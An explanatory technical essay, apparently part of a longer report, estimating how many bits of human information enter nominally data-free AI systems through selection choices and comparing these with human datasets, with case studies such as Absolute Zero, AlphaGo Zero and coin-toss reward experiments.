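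The training set has 164 million tokens, or about 80,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the filter made at least 80,000 decisions. These decisions carry very little human information because a program made them all using one threshold, and the random weights carry none. People can add information through their choice of threshold, grid size and number of states, and through the decision to use cellular automata at all. Lee and colleagues note that the token frequencies in their sequences resemble those of natural data. If somebody picked this generator from 100 others because of that resemblance, the choice would carry up to 6.6 bits about natural data.

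### One bit between two models

Suppose a team chooses between two models, one trained on a large collection of human text and the other on chess games against itself. Given the two models, the choice carries at most 1 bit. But if the team keeps the text model, it also gets all the facts, phrasing and prejudices that the model learned from the text.

The count of 1 bit is correct for anyone who already has both models, but it doesn't measure the information in the kept model on its own. Let D be the text and T the text model. If the team chooses by tossing a coin, and an outsider can tell the models apart, the kept model contains ½ · I(D;T) bits about the text on average. If the outsider learns that the coin favoured the text model, the figure is I(D;T). The size of the parameter file sets a crude upper limit. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can hold at most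 112 billion bits.

Kumar and Garrabrant call the decision about whether to use human models at all "a configuration bit". They think designers should probably settle it early, because they see human modelling as worth doing very well or not at all.

A candidate has this problem if different human text would have changed it, as is true of the text model but not the chess model. As with the verifier, the log2 N limit covers the total only if no candidate has this problem.

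### Recipes that won on human benchmarks

A prover that starts from random parameters and learns from axioms may still contain human information through its design. Its developers probably use an architecture and an optimiser that became standard because they did well on human-made benchmarks. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first succeeded at translation between human languages.

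Arora and Zhang note that each published model carries some information about the test set, which passes to newer models when teams borrow its design or code. Their description lengths give a rough upper limit in one case, the recipe that ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264 took from AlexNet. Describing these two models to a referee who doesn't know AlexNet takes 303 to 526 more bits, so the recipe could have passed on at most about 500 bits, and much of that may have nothing to do with any test set.

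Research on pre-pretraining shows a shorter chain of inherited choices. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) compared formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by measuring a model's loss on natural language after 500 to 4,000 updates on each formal language. The most efficient option was 500 updates on k-Shuffle Dyck, a language of matched brackets of k kinds in which pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". If the candidates were four languages at four training lengths, choosing one of the 16 combinations carries at most 4 bits about natural language.

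Later projects inherit selection bits when they reuse settings chosen in earlier work. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses k-Shuffle Dyck as its main synthetic task because earlier work had reported that it helped models learn natural-language grammar. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also follows the earlier approach, including the 500 updates, and reports from tests on English and five other European languages that the method doesn't always help. A count based on these projects' own logs would assign zero bits to the settings they reused. To count the inherited bits, someone would have to follow the citations back to each comparison and add the logarithm of the number of options compared.

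### Choices before and after the experiment

Mao and colleagues state that their bound does not count information from earlier protocol choices that depended on labels, or from the full scores a team reports. Their project has examples of both.

Before the main experiments, 1,224 exploratory runs covered four checkpoints, three data mixtures, 34 configurations and three random seeds. The results informed the choice of learning rate and of the weight on one term in the loss. Choosing one of 34 configurations by accuracy carries at most 5.1 bits about the verifier. Choosing the best of eight runs later adds at most 3 bits, so more bits can enter before the usual count begins than after it.

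Mao and colleagues also report the result of every run. Their main scan of checkpoints has 636 runs, each scored on 200 problems, so the final scores could carry up to 4,900 bits. None of this information enters models that have finished training, but it can reach later models if another team uses the results to design its own runs.

### Choices nobody wrote down

A laboratory that starts 20 projects and releases the model from one of them has made a choice worth up to 4.3 bits. Outsiders rarely know how many projects it dropped, but for a fixed list of candidates, a generous guess at the number adds few bits to the count. Even a choice among a million secretly trained models would carry at most 20 bits.

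The information from informal looks at a model's outputs is harder to bound, because each look can change what the team does next. Suppose an engineer reads some outputs every day for 100 days, and each day either leaves the training alone or makes one of three changes. These decisions carry at most 200 bits. If the engineer leaves the training alone on 95% of days, chosen unpredictably, they carry about 37 bits. Forgetting half of the looks removes half of the bits from the count, a much larger error than the one bit lost by forgetting half of a fixed list of candidates.

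### An audit of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that sets its own programming exercises and learns by solving them. In each exercise, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for setting exercises that it solves only some of the time. The only program supplied at the start returns its input unchanged.

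Unusually, Zhao and colleagues list many ideas that they tried and dropped. This makes it possible to count their reported options:

| Decision | Options | Most bits | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 | 2.6 | Human-made coding and maths problems |
| Types of exercise and training of the exercise-setter | 5 | 2.3 | Human-made coding and maths problems |
| Extra exercise: predict a program's error | 2 | 1 | Later performance |
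| Programs built from earlier programs | 2 | 1 | Performance |
| First exercises: the model's own or LeetCode's | 2 | 1 | Human-made coding and maths problems |
| Which past exercises to show as examples | 2 | 1 | Simplicity and risk of collapse |
| Four extra rewards, each on or off | 16 | 4 | Performance |
| How to combine rewards | 4 | 2 | Stability of training |
| Remove comments from programs | 2 | 1 | Performance |
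| Remove global variables | 2 | 1 | The model's own exercises |
| Total | | 17 | |

The total is an upper bound for these options, because some comparisons may have added no bits. For example, Zhao and colleagues may have compared the five variants after settling the design. They used the same hyperparameters for every run, so the table has no row for the learning rate, even though somebody had to choose it.

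The count of 17 bits also leaves out the six English prompts that people wrote for the model, one for each of its two roles in each type of exercise. If the prompts average 200 words, they come to 12,000 bits at Arora and Zhang's rate of 10 bits a word, though most of the wording probably makes no difference to the result.

The starting models matter far more. All six had already been trained on human text or code, so the "zero data" in the project's description refers only to the self-play stage. The most successful seven-billion-parameter model, which specialised in code, averaged 40.2% on the human-made problems before self-play and 50.4% afterwards, so it started with about four fifths of its final score. After code models did well at this size, Zhao and colleagues tested smaller and larger ones, so scores on human problems influenced which models they trained next.

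The LeetCode row is a small version of the two-model example. Zhao and colleagues tried using programming problems from LeetCode, which were written by people, as the first exercises. Coding scores rose early in training but later levelled off at about the same level as before, and maths scores were lower. The team kept the model's own exercises. The choice carries at most 1 bit either way, but choosing LeetCode would also have brought in a whole dataset.

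Lee and colleagues' project has fewer visible decisions, but human text influenced some of them. They searched a grid of learning rates and weight decays (a setting that keeps parameters small) for each method. They also found that the best complexity for the automata depends on the human data the model trains on next. Simpler patterns work better before code, and more complex ones work better before web text and maths. If a team tried 25 grid points at each of four levels of complexity, and kept whichever of the 100 combinations had the lowest loss on its human text, the choice would carry at most 6.6 bits about that text.

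Those bits could matter to Lee and colleagues' longer-term aim. They hope that models will one day learn general skills entirely from synthetic data and then train on only a small, curated amount of human text, partly because human text contains biases. Tuning the generator would then be one of the few remaining ways for uncurated text to affect the model. In the experiments, however, the models went on to train on between 4 and 98 billion tokens of human text and code, which makes 6.6 bits irrelevant by comparison.

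### Registering the candidates in advance

As one remedy, a team can publish its list of candidates, its evaluation set and its rule for choosing before it sees any scores, then log every score and decision, including any decision to give up. For an adaptive search, the team registers the form of the feedback and the program that designs each new trial. Outsiders can then check the number of bits.

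Mao and colleagues specified six tests for one experiment before the formal runs. They chose the analyses behind another 290 tests after inspecting results. They corrected for the number of tests, but acknowledge that this correction can't account for all their earlier choices of protocol and hypothesis.

Registration makes it possible to count the information used to choose among candidates, but not the information the candidates already contain. A team could register the text model and the chess model, follow its plan exactly and truthfully report 1 bit, however much information was already in the two models. The log also omits any times people looked at the outputs without recording it.

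A team can reduce its own influence on the list by drawing settings at random from a much wider range. The search must then supply the bits that experience would have supplied, and the log records them. The number of tries needed grows quickly. If ten settings each have a range ten times as wide, a random draw lands in the engineer's preferred region on average only once in ten billion tries.

### Describing the model to a stranger

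The other remedy adapts Arora and Zhang's referee. The team has to tell a hypothetical reader how to reproduce its model. This reader understands mathematics and computers but has never seen human writing or any result on a human-made benchmark. The length of the description therefore accounts for the list of settings, the inherited recipe and the protocol, because the reader has no other way to learn about them. It also accounts for the effects of choices that nobody logged, if the reader must reproduce those effects.

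For Absolute Zero, the description would have to include the starting model's parameters or the human data behind them, so it would be enormous. For a prover like Minimo, the description might need only the rules of logic and the training program. If that program is as long as 5,000 English words, the same rate of 10 bits a word gives 50,000 bits.

Many of those bits would describe logic or computing rather than people, so the method can greatly overstate human influence. It can also understate that influence, because Arora and Zhang's referee has to reproduce only the claimed result. If a team keeps one of eight provers because they like its proof style, but claim only that it can prove 500 theorems, the referee could match that claim with a prover that writes in another style. The description would then leave out the team's taste. To include it, the team would have to name the style as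 part of the result, and they may not know which traits their choices have favoured.

The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang let a description refer to a known technique by a textbook's ISBN and page number. They also don't count the instructions for decompressing a description if every paper uses the same method. For a reader without any human writing, the team would have to spell out what the textbooks say. Because no such reader exists, the people who write the description have to guess what to explain, and they could easily leave out something they learned from other people and now take for granted.

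## How do the bits of selection compare with the bits in a human dataset?

A data-free project might take in about a thousand bits from the people who choose its settings, while the text that trains a large language model takes tens of trillions of bits to store. The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that selection is negligible. "The information in a dataset" can mean the length of the compressed data, the bits in human labels, the amount a model stores, or the regularities a model can learn. For a single collection of text, these measures can differ by a factor of 2,000.

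### The length of compressed text

Any program that predicts text can also compress it. If a language model gives the next token a probability p, a method called arithmetic coding can record that token in about log2(1/p) bits. Likely tokens then take few bits and surprising ones take many. The compressed length of a text x is

L(x) = Σ log2(1/p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

which equals the number of tokens times the model's average loss per token, or *cross-entropy*.

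Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with eight billion parameters, one of Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, that learned from 15 trillion tokens. A token of English has about 4 characters, and Arora and Zhang's rate for English was 1 bit per character. Together these give

15 × 10^12 tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 6 × 10^13 bits

A collection ten times as large would take about ten times as many bits.

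The length depends on the predictor used to encode the text. A predictor that treats 100,000 possible tokens as equally likely needs 16.6 bits per token, or 2.5 × 10^14 bits for the same text. A better predictor than today's models would need fewer than 6 × 10^13 bits. The count also includes arbitrary details, such as typing errors, phone numbers and lottery results. A random digit takes log2 10 = 3.3 bits to record, while a character of English takes about 1, so by this measure a page of random digits holds about three times as much information as a page of a novel with the same number of characters.

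### Labels and comparisons

Human labels are easier to count. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, so the labels hold at most

1.28 million × log2 1,000 = 12.8 million bits

The picture largely determines the label, so most of this information isn't specific to the people who did the labelling. The best model in Recht and colleagues' comparison got 82.9% of the original evaluation images right. Someone with a model that accurate could guess most labels correctly and would need an average of only about 2.4 bits per image to correct the errors, or 3 million bits for the whole set.

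When a person picks the better of two chatbot answers, the choice carries at most one bit. It carries less than that about what people in general prefer, because individuals disagree. If each person sides with the majority 80% of the time, and either answer was equally likely to be the majority's preference, one choice carries 1 − H_b(0.8) = 0.28 bits about the majority's preference. A set of 100,000 such comparisons, each on a different pair, then carries roughly 28,000 bits about majority preferences.

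### What a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured the limit on how much a model can memorise by training small GPT-style models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern that could help a model predict it. A trained model that could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits must have memorised part of it. They added up these reductions over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped growing.

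Storage in a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough to hold about 36,000 complete sequences. Across all sizes, the models stored roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits don't go toward storage. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the parameters that would store the most.

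At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can store 2.9 × 10^10 bits. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the experiment had at most 20 million parameters. If the extrapolation holds, the model can store about one bit for every 2,000 bits of its compressed training text, or 0.002 bits per token.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate what a model knows about particular examples from what it knows about language and the world. They call knowledge of particular examples *unintended memorisation*. With X for the dataset, Θ for the process that generates such data and Θ̂ for the trained model, it is

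H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

which is how much the trained model still helps someone who already understands the general process. A model that can multiply may give the right value for 2^100 without having memorised the answer. To estimate the quantity, they let a larger model, trained on much more text, stand in for Θ. As the training set outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

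The count should include memorised passages if the concern is that private details will leak from the training text. Kumar and Garrabrant worried instead about models of what people approve of, and that knowledge would mostly be part of the general patterns.

### Structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure the general patterns alone. They imagine describing a dataset in two parts, first a program that predicts the data and then the details that the program gets wrong. A longer program may predict better, so there is a best compromise between the two lengths. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

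|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data and the remaining term its time-bounded entropy. A random string has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely. A string that just repeats 01 has little of either, since a short program predicts it perfectly.

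Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the length from the training of a neural network. In *prequential coding*, the network predicts each new example before training on it, and the sender records the example using that prediction. The receiver trains an identical network on the decoded examples, so both finish with the same model. The estimated length of the model is the number of extra bits spent along the way because the network had not finished learning:

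Σ (log2(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log2(1/P_M(Z_i)))

Here Z_i is the example at step i, P_i is the network at that step, and P_M is the final network. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the message takes 7 million bits. The final network could encode the same tokens in 4 million bits, so the other 3 million count as structure the network learned.

Finzi and colleagues note that this subtraction is a heuristic. They also use a stricter method, in which a second network learns from examples generated by the first, and only the difference between the two networks' predictions counts toward the total. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the stricter one, though both methods tend to rank datasets similarly. By the stricter method, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and small images.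 Web text had the most structure of the three. The images took the most bits in total, but more than 99% of those bits were noise, such as exact pixel values.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as (D/D_0)^(−β) after D tokens. The area between this curve and its final value, for a dataset of 𝒟 tokens and unlimited computing power, is

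β/(1−β) · D_0^β · 𝒟^(1−β)

Illustrative values for English are β = 0.28 and D_0 = 2.2 billion tokens, with the loss in nats. For 15 trillion tokens, the formula then gives 4.9 × 10^11 nats, or about 7 × 10^11 bits, which is 1.2% of the compressed length. At Morris and colleagues' rate, a model would need about 200 billion parameters to store that much, so an eight-billion-parameter model could learn only part of it.

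Even epiplexity doesn't specifically measure information about people. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and other games from their rules by playing against itself. The rules and the training program are short, and computation can't add information in Shannon's sense, yet the trained network takes megabytes to store and contains much that chess players would recognise as knowledge. Epiplexity can count this knowledge, none of which has to come from human games, because it assumes an observer with too little computing time to rerun the training.

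Simple rules can also generate a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three one-dimensional cellular automata, whose programs were all about equally short. One produced regular patterns that the models learned almost at once, one produced apparent noise that they never learned to predict, and the third produced a mixture from which they kept learning. A data-free model can therefore hold billions of bits of structure while containing almost no information about people.

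Human text can also teach a model more structure than its writers needed to write it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In his example, a model that predicts the murderer's name near the end of a mystery has to work out who did it, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

### A data-free project beside three datasets

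A hypothetical team trains a prover without human data. It chooses among eight seeds, 200 settings and 31 checkpoints. Later it makes 50 adaptive queries to an evaluation set of 10,000 examples and receives an exact accuracy for each query. It also inherits a recipe from earlier projects. We assume this recipe holds 500 bits, which is about the upper limit for the recipe that later image classifiers took from AlexNet.

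| Item | Arithmetic | Bits | Multiple of the project's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 seeds | log2 8 | 3 | |
| One of 200 settings | log2 200 | 7.6 | |
| One of 31 checkpoints | log2 31 | 5.0 | |
| 50 adaptive queries | 50 × log2 10,001 | 664 | |
| Inherited recipe | assumed | 500 | |
| Project total | | 1,180 | 1 |
| 100,000 preference comparisons | 100,000 × 1 | 100,000 | 85 |
| ImageNet training labels | 1.28 million × log2 1,000 | 12.8 million | 10,800 |
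| 15 trillion tokens of text | 15 × 10^12 × 4 × 1 | 6 × 10^13 | 51 billion |

The project's total leaves out information from sources such as unrecorded looks at the model's outputs, and it depends heavily on how much feedback each query returns. If the team learned from each query only whether the model had improved, and it improved at most seven times, the total would fall to about 540 bits. If each query returned right or wrong for every example, and the examples were true-or-false questions, the team could learn all 10,000 labels. The total would then be about 10,500 bits, and the preference dataset would contain less than ten times as many.

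The 51 billion in the last row is an estimate divided by an upper limit. The listed choices could carry at most 1,180 bits, and may carry far fewer. Writing the text down takes roughly 6 × 10^13 bits, but no single model stores all of that. If we count only what an eight-billion-parameter model can store, the ratio drops to 24 million.

### The same source on both sides

Most of the bits in a dataset are irrelevant to concerns about what a model knows about people. In the earlier example, 10,000 mathematicians each judged two proofs, and 80% preferred the shorter one. Recording their judgements takes about 7,200 bits, but the judgements carry at most 13.3 bits about what share of mathematicians like short proofs, because only the number who chose the short proof matters for that, and it has 10,001 possible values. A hundred times as many judgements would raise the limit to only 19.9 bits.

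Selection bits have no such padding, because they are defined as mutual information with the source. A fair comparison therefore uses the same source V for both and compares I(V; dataset) with I(V; C_K | C). Neither can exceed H(V), however large the dataset is.

Either the dataset or the selection can then carry more bits. Let V be the taste of one team whose members have never published anything about proofs, with 2^20 equally likely possibilities. The 15 trillion tokens may contain a lot of information about mathematicians in general, but if they contain none about how this team differs from the rest, they carry zero bits about V, while the halving search with 20 runs carries 20 bits.

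Let V instead be human psychology in general. The text would match the project's ceiling if it held 1,180 bits about V, about as much as 200 words of English can hold. Web text almost certainly holds far more, even after we discount repetition. So the dataset very probably contains more bits about V than selection can supply, but nobody knows whether it contains a thousand times more or a billion times more.

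*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a suitable quantity, the mutual information I(r*; r̂), where r* is the reward a designer truly wants and r̂ is the substitute reward the system builds from the designer's choices. This quantity is a lower limit on the number of bits needed to represent those choices, so a message of k bits can convey at most k bits about r*. The comparisons in the table can therefore convey at most 100,000 bits about r*, and the project at most 1,180 bits about the same r*.

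*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large I(r*; r̂). If so, this supports Shah's view that keeping human information out is a poor goal for a system that has to act on what people want. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of I(r*; r̂) for human values or psychology, and calculating it for real people would require a probability distribution over everything they might want.

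A more modest test could measure how much a model helps predict people's answers to a fixed set of questions. Mao and colleagues describe a measure for this called predictive V-information (here V is a family of predictors, not the source). It counts only the information that the chosen predictors can use, so unlike Shannon's measure, it can grow through computation. If predictors needed 1 bit per answer without the model and 0.6 bits with it, the model would supply 400 usable bits on 1,000 questions. Running the test on a prover before and after selection would allow both channels to be compared on one scale, but only for those questions and predictors.

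### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random parameters and learned only from self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

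Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the Go server KGS. A player can choose among at most 362 moves, counting a pass, so recording a move takes at most log2 362 = 8.5 bits. Their network predicted 60.4% of the human moves in a test set. A simple code that uses these predictions needs about 4.3 bits per move, even if it treats every move other than the predicted one as equally likely. For a collection of 30 million positions (an assumed size), the human moves take about 130 million bits with this code and at most 255 million without the predictions.

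AlphaGo Zero's tuning was much smaller. A program called a Gaussian process optimiser chose the settings for AlphaGo Zero's *tree search*, the procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. DeepMind tuned these settings once for the three-day run and again for a larger 40-day run. Silver and colleagues don't say how many trials this took, but *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same kind of tuning for the earlier AlphaGo. Each tuning task involved three to ten settings, and in each trial AlphaGo played 50 games against a fixed version of itself. Chen and colleagues expected to find good settings within a few hundred trials.

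A trial of 50 games can end with 51 different numbers of wins, so it provides at most 5.7 bits, and 300 trials provide at most about 1,700. The number of possible settings gives a tighter upper limit. If each of ten settings has 100 distinguishable values, the final choice carries at most 66 bits, and two rounds of tuning carry at most 133.

AlphaGo Zero's training also included checkpoint selection. Every 1,000 steps, a new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. A checkpoint of equal strength would pass by luck about 2% of the time. The shorter run had 700 of these tests and the longer one 3,100, so their yes-or-no results add at most 3,800 bits. Tuning brings the total to about 3,900 bits, and the human moves contain between 33,000 and 65,000 times as many.

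However, none of these 3,900 bits has to contain information about people. The program played both sides of every game, and the rules determined the winner. For a given set of candidates, the results could show which settings and checkpoints are good at Go, but nothing about human players. Information from people could still enter through the design. Silver and colleagues took the network architecture from image recognition and chose the training hyperparameters to match. They also list the knowledge of Go they built in, such as the rules, the grid of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

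Chen and colleagues report another possible route for information from human games to enter AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, judged positions partly with a neural network and partly with *rollouts*, quick simulated games played to the end. As AlphaGo improved, tuning gave more and more weight to the network, which eventually led the team to drop rollouts from AlphaGo Zero. The choice to keep or drop them carries at most 1 bit, but it was based on results from programs that had learned from human games. AlphaZero in turn reused AlphaGo Zero's settings, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), so a log of AlphaZero's own tuning would not include any information those settings carried.

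AlphaGo Zero also makes it possible to estimate how much of the human record is about Go itself. Silver and colleagues found that after three days of self-play, its network predicted 49.0% of the moves in professional games it had never seen. A network of the same size, trained on human games for three days, predicted 54.3%. With the same simple code as before, encoding a professional's move takes 8.5 bits without any knowledge of Go, 5.3 bits with AlphaGo Zero's network and 4.9 bits with the human-trained one. Self-play therefore provides about 87% of the saving that human games provide.

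This estimate is rough, because the code uses only each network's most probable move, and the human-trained network learned from amateurs rather than professionals. Still, it suggests that most of what makes human moves predictable comes from the game, and that the millions of bits in the human record are far more than AlphaGo learned about the people who played.

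## Can a few bits of selection change a system a lot?

A choice that carries only a few bits can change a system a lot, because the bit count limits only how much information the choice conveys. Suppose a team chooses between a prover that can prove almost anything and one that can prove almost nothing. That choice carries at most 1 bit. Mao and colleagues add this caveat to their own lemma, noting that "one bit can choose between a perfect and a poor candidate". The effect depends on how much the candidates differ, so researchers have to measure it separately.

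### Sixteen runs with coin-toss rewards

In another coin-toss experiment with OLMo-2, Mao and colleagues produced candidates that differed greatly. They used the last checkpoint from pre-training, which used mostly web text, and the first from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. Each checkpoint generated four answers to each of 500 arithmetic problems, and a coin toss determined whether each answer received a reward. They stored the answers and rewards, then trained both checkpoints on them. They did this 16 times, with new answers and coin tosses each time.

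The mid-training checkpoint began at 13.5% accuracy on 200 test problems. After training on answers from the pre-training checkpoint, its 16 runs averaged 18.0%. Nine runs ended below 13.5%, six of them below 5%, and the best run reached 80.0%. Choosing that run takes at most log2 16 = 4 bits, and it scores 62 points higher than the average run.

A team that compared fewer of these runs would still have gained a lot. The table shows the average score of the best run in a random subset of the 16.

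| Runs compared | Most bits | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 42.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 59.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 80.0% |

Luck with the test problems explains little of this. A score of 80% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. A choice that carries 4 bits of information can inflate the winner's score by at most 8.3 points on average, according to the mutual-information limit on evaluation overfitting.

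Some of the difference probably comes from how the models present their answers. OLMo-2 sometimes answers a problem and then invents another one, and the scoring program can pick up a number from the invented problem. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of an invented problem, the 16 runs averaged 38.4% instead of 18.0%. They also rescored 15 coin-toss runs that had ended at 50% or more in their main scan of checkpoints, counting only answers on a line in the requested format. All 15 fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero. A team that keeps the top scorer may therefore be selecting for how a model formats its answers as much as for its skill in arithmetic.

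### The same bits at other checkpoints

Four bits of selection made much less difference when the candidates came from the pre-training checkpoint. Each row below summarises 16 runs, so choosing one carries at most 4 bits.

| Checkpoint in training | Answers written by | Start | Average run | Best run | Gain from choosing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 6.4 |
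| Pre-training | Mid-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 8.6 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 62.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% | 29.8 |

For a given set of answers, both checkpoints trained on the same text with the same rewards, so the difference must come from the models. Mid-training had included school-style maths problems similar to those in the test. The mid-training checkpoint may already have learned most of what it needed to solve the test problems, so a few lucky updates were enough to make it use what it had learned.

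Results also varied widely within mid-training. In the main scan, Mao and colleagues did eight coin-toss runs from each of twelve mid-training checkpoints. The best of the eight scored 89.5% at one checkpoint and 20.0% at another, which had scored 19.0% before the runs. All 200 coin-toss runs from pre-training checkpoints ended below 50%.

Choosing when to stop a run can matter as much as choosing between runs. One mid-training model was trained on general-knowledge questions inside a maths prompt, again with coin-toss rewards. Its arithmetic score reached 86.0% after 300 steps and fell to 22.5% by step 500. Mao and colleagues scored it six times, including once before training, so choosing one of those six checkpoints would have carried at most 2.6 bits. Choosing step 300 over step 500 would have raised the score by 63.5 points. Of the 96 mid-training runs in the main scan, 35 scored at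 least 50% at some evaluation, but only 15 did so at the last one.

### Checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning

Runs with meaningful training data usually vary far less. In a typical fine-tuning run by Chang and colleagues, the best and worst checkpoints were only 3.5 points apart, so even a perfect choice could gain little. Choosing by accuracy had no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint.

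Choosing a checkpoint can also make the result worse. Many teams keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the evaluation set. That choice can carry as many bits as choosing by accuracy, but in 60 mathematical runs it selected models 0.70 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.37 points. Compared with choosing by loss, choosing by accuracy gained 0.71 points, and choosing by agreement among the checkpoints, which uses no labels, gained 0.85 points.

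Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, fixing their procedure before training began. They chose checkpoints with 1,024 questions and tested the choices on 4,000 others. Choosing by loss again did 0.96 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy did 0.09 points better, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22, so the gain could be zero.

The best of N candidates can be at most √(N−1) standard deviations above their average. If the accuracies of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best is at most 3 points above average. Mao and colleagues' 16 scores had a standard deviation of 20.6 points, so the best could have been up to 80 points above average, and it was 62 points above.

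### A flipped sign

A single bit in a training program can reverse what the program does. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a change to their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people would rate lowest. The same mistake flipped a second sign, which happened to keep the text fluent. The raters' instructions called for very low ratings for sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

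Someone who has both versions of the program needs only 1 bit to know which one ran. The bit had such a large effect because the reward program had already learned from human ratings to tell good text from bad, and the sign only set the direction of training. A system with no information about what people like or dislike could not have gone wrong in this way. Kumar and Garrabrant imagined a similar toy case, in which an objective has the wrong sign.

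### Training 13 parameters

A few hundred bits can have a large effect during training too. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, on 7,500 maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They froze the original parameters and fixed a set of random directions in which the model's weight matrices could move. Training could adjust only 13 numbers, shared across the network, which set how far the matrices moved in those directions.

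Each of the 13 numbers takes 16 bits, so someone who has the original model and the random directions needs at most 208 more bits to reconstruct the trained model. The model went through the problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass and getting a yes-or-no reward for each attempt. The 90,000 rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers could store at most 208. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates and kept the best, which adds at most 2.8 bits.

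Accuracy on GSM8K rose to about 91%, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's text gives 76% before training, a gain of 15 points. Its table, which takes starting scores from another team's work, gives 88.2% before training and 91.8% afterwards, a gain of 3.6 points. The table shows larger gains on harder problems. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change all of them.

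When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, training the same 13 numbers brought accuracy to only 83%, compared with 91% with rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter for getting the answer right, and that a model learning by imitation has to use capacity on them. A reward carries much less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer is correct.

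Morris and colleagues suggest that so few numbers could help so much because the model may already know how to solve the problems and only need a different style, such as writing longer solutions. This fits Mao and colleagues' findings about checkpoints and answer formats. It also fits the finding that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, since Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and say the result may not carry over to fields such as creative writing.

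No team could train enough fixed candidates to get 208 bits from choosing among them, but an adaptive search could get that many from 208 unpredictable yes-or-no answers. So the bit count alone doesn't rule out a long hyperparameter search changing a model as much as this training did.

### What one hyperparameter can reveal about a person

Even a few bits can be a serious leak. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of points. Its one hyperparameter sets the penalty for points on the wrong side of the boundary. With the original 40 points, raising this setting lowered accuracy. When they added eight outliers to one group, the best value became about 8. Anyone who sees the chosen value can therefore guess whether the data included the outliers.

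Whether the outliers are present is at most 1 bit of information. If the points represented patients in a study of some disease, that bit might be the fact they wanted to keep private. Papernot and Steinke constructed the example to show that a leak is possible, and they describe hyperparameters as a narrow channel.

Differential privacy can fail to protect people when a team keeps the best of several private runs. Suppose one person's data can change the probability of any result of a single run by a factor of at most e^ε. Papernot and Steinke point out that for the best of m runs, the factor can grow to e^(mε). The best run is poor only if all m runs are poor. If one person's data changes each run's chance of being poor by a factor of e^ε, it changes the chance that all m are poor by a factor of e^(mε).

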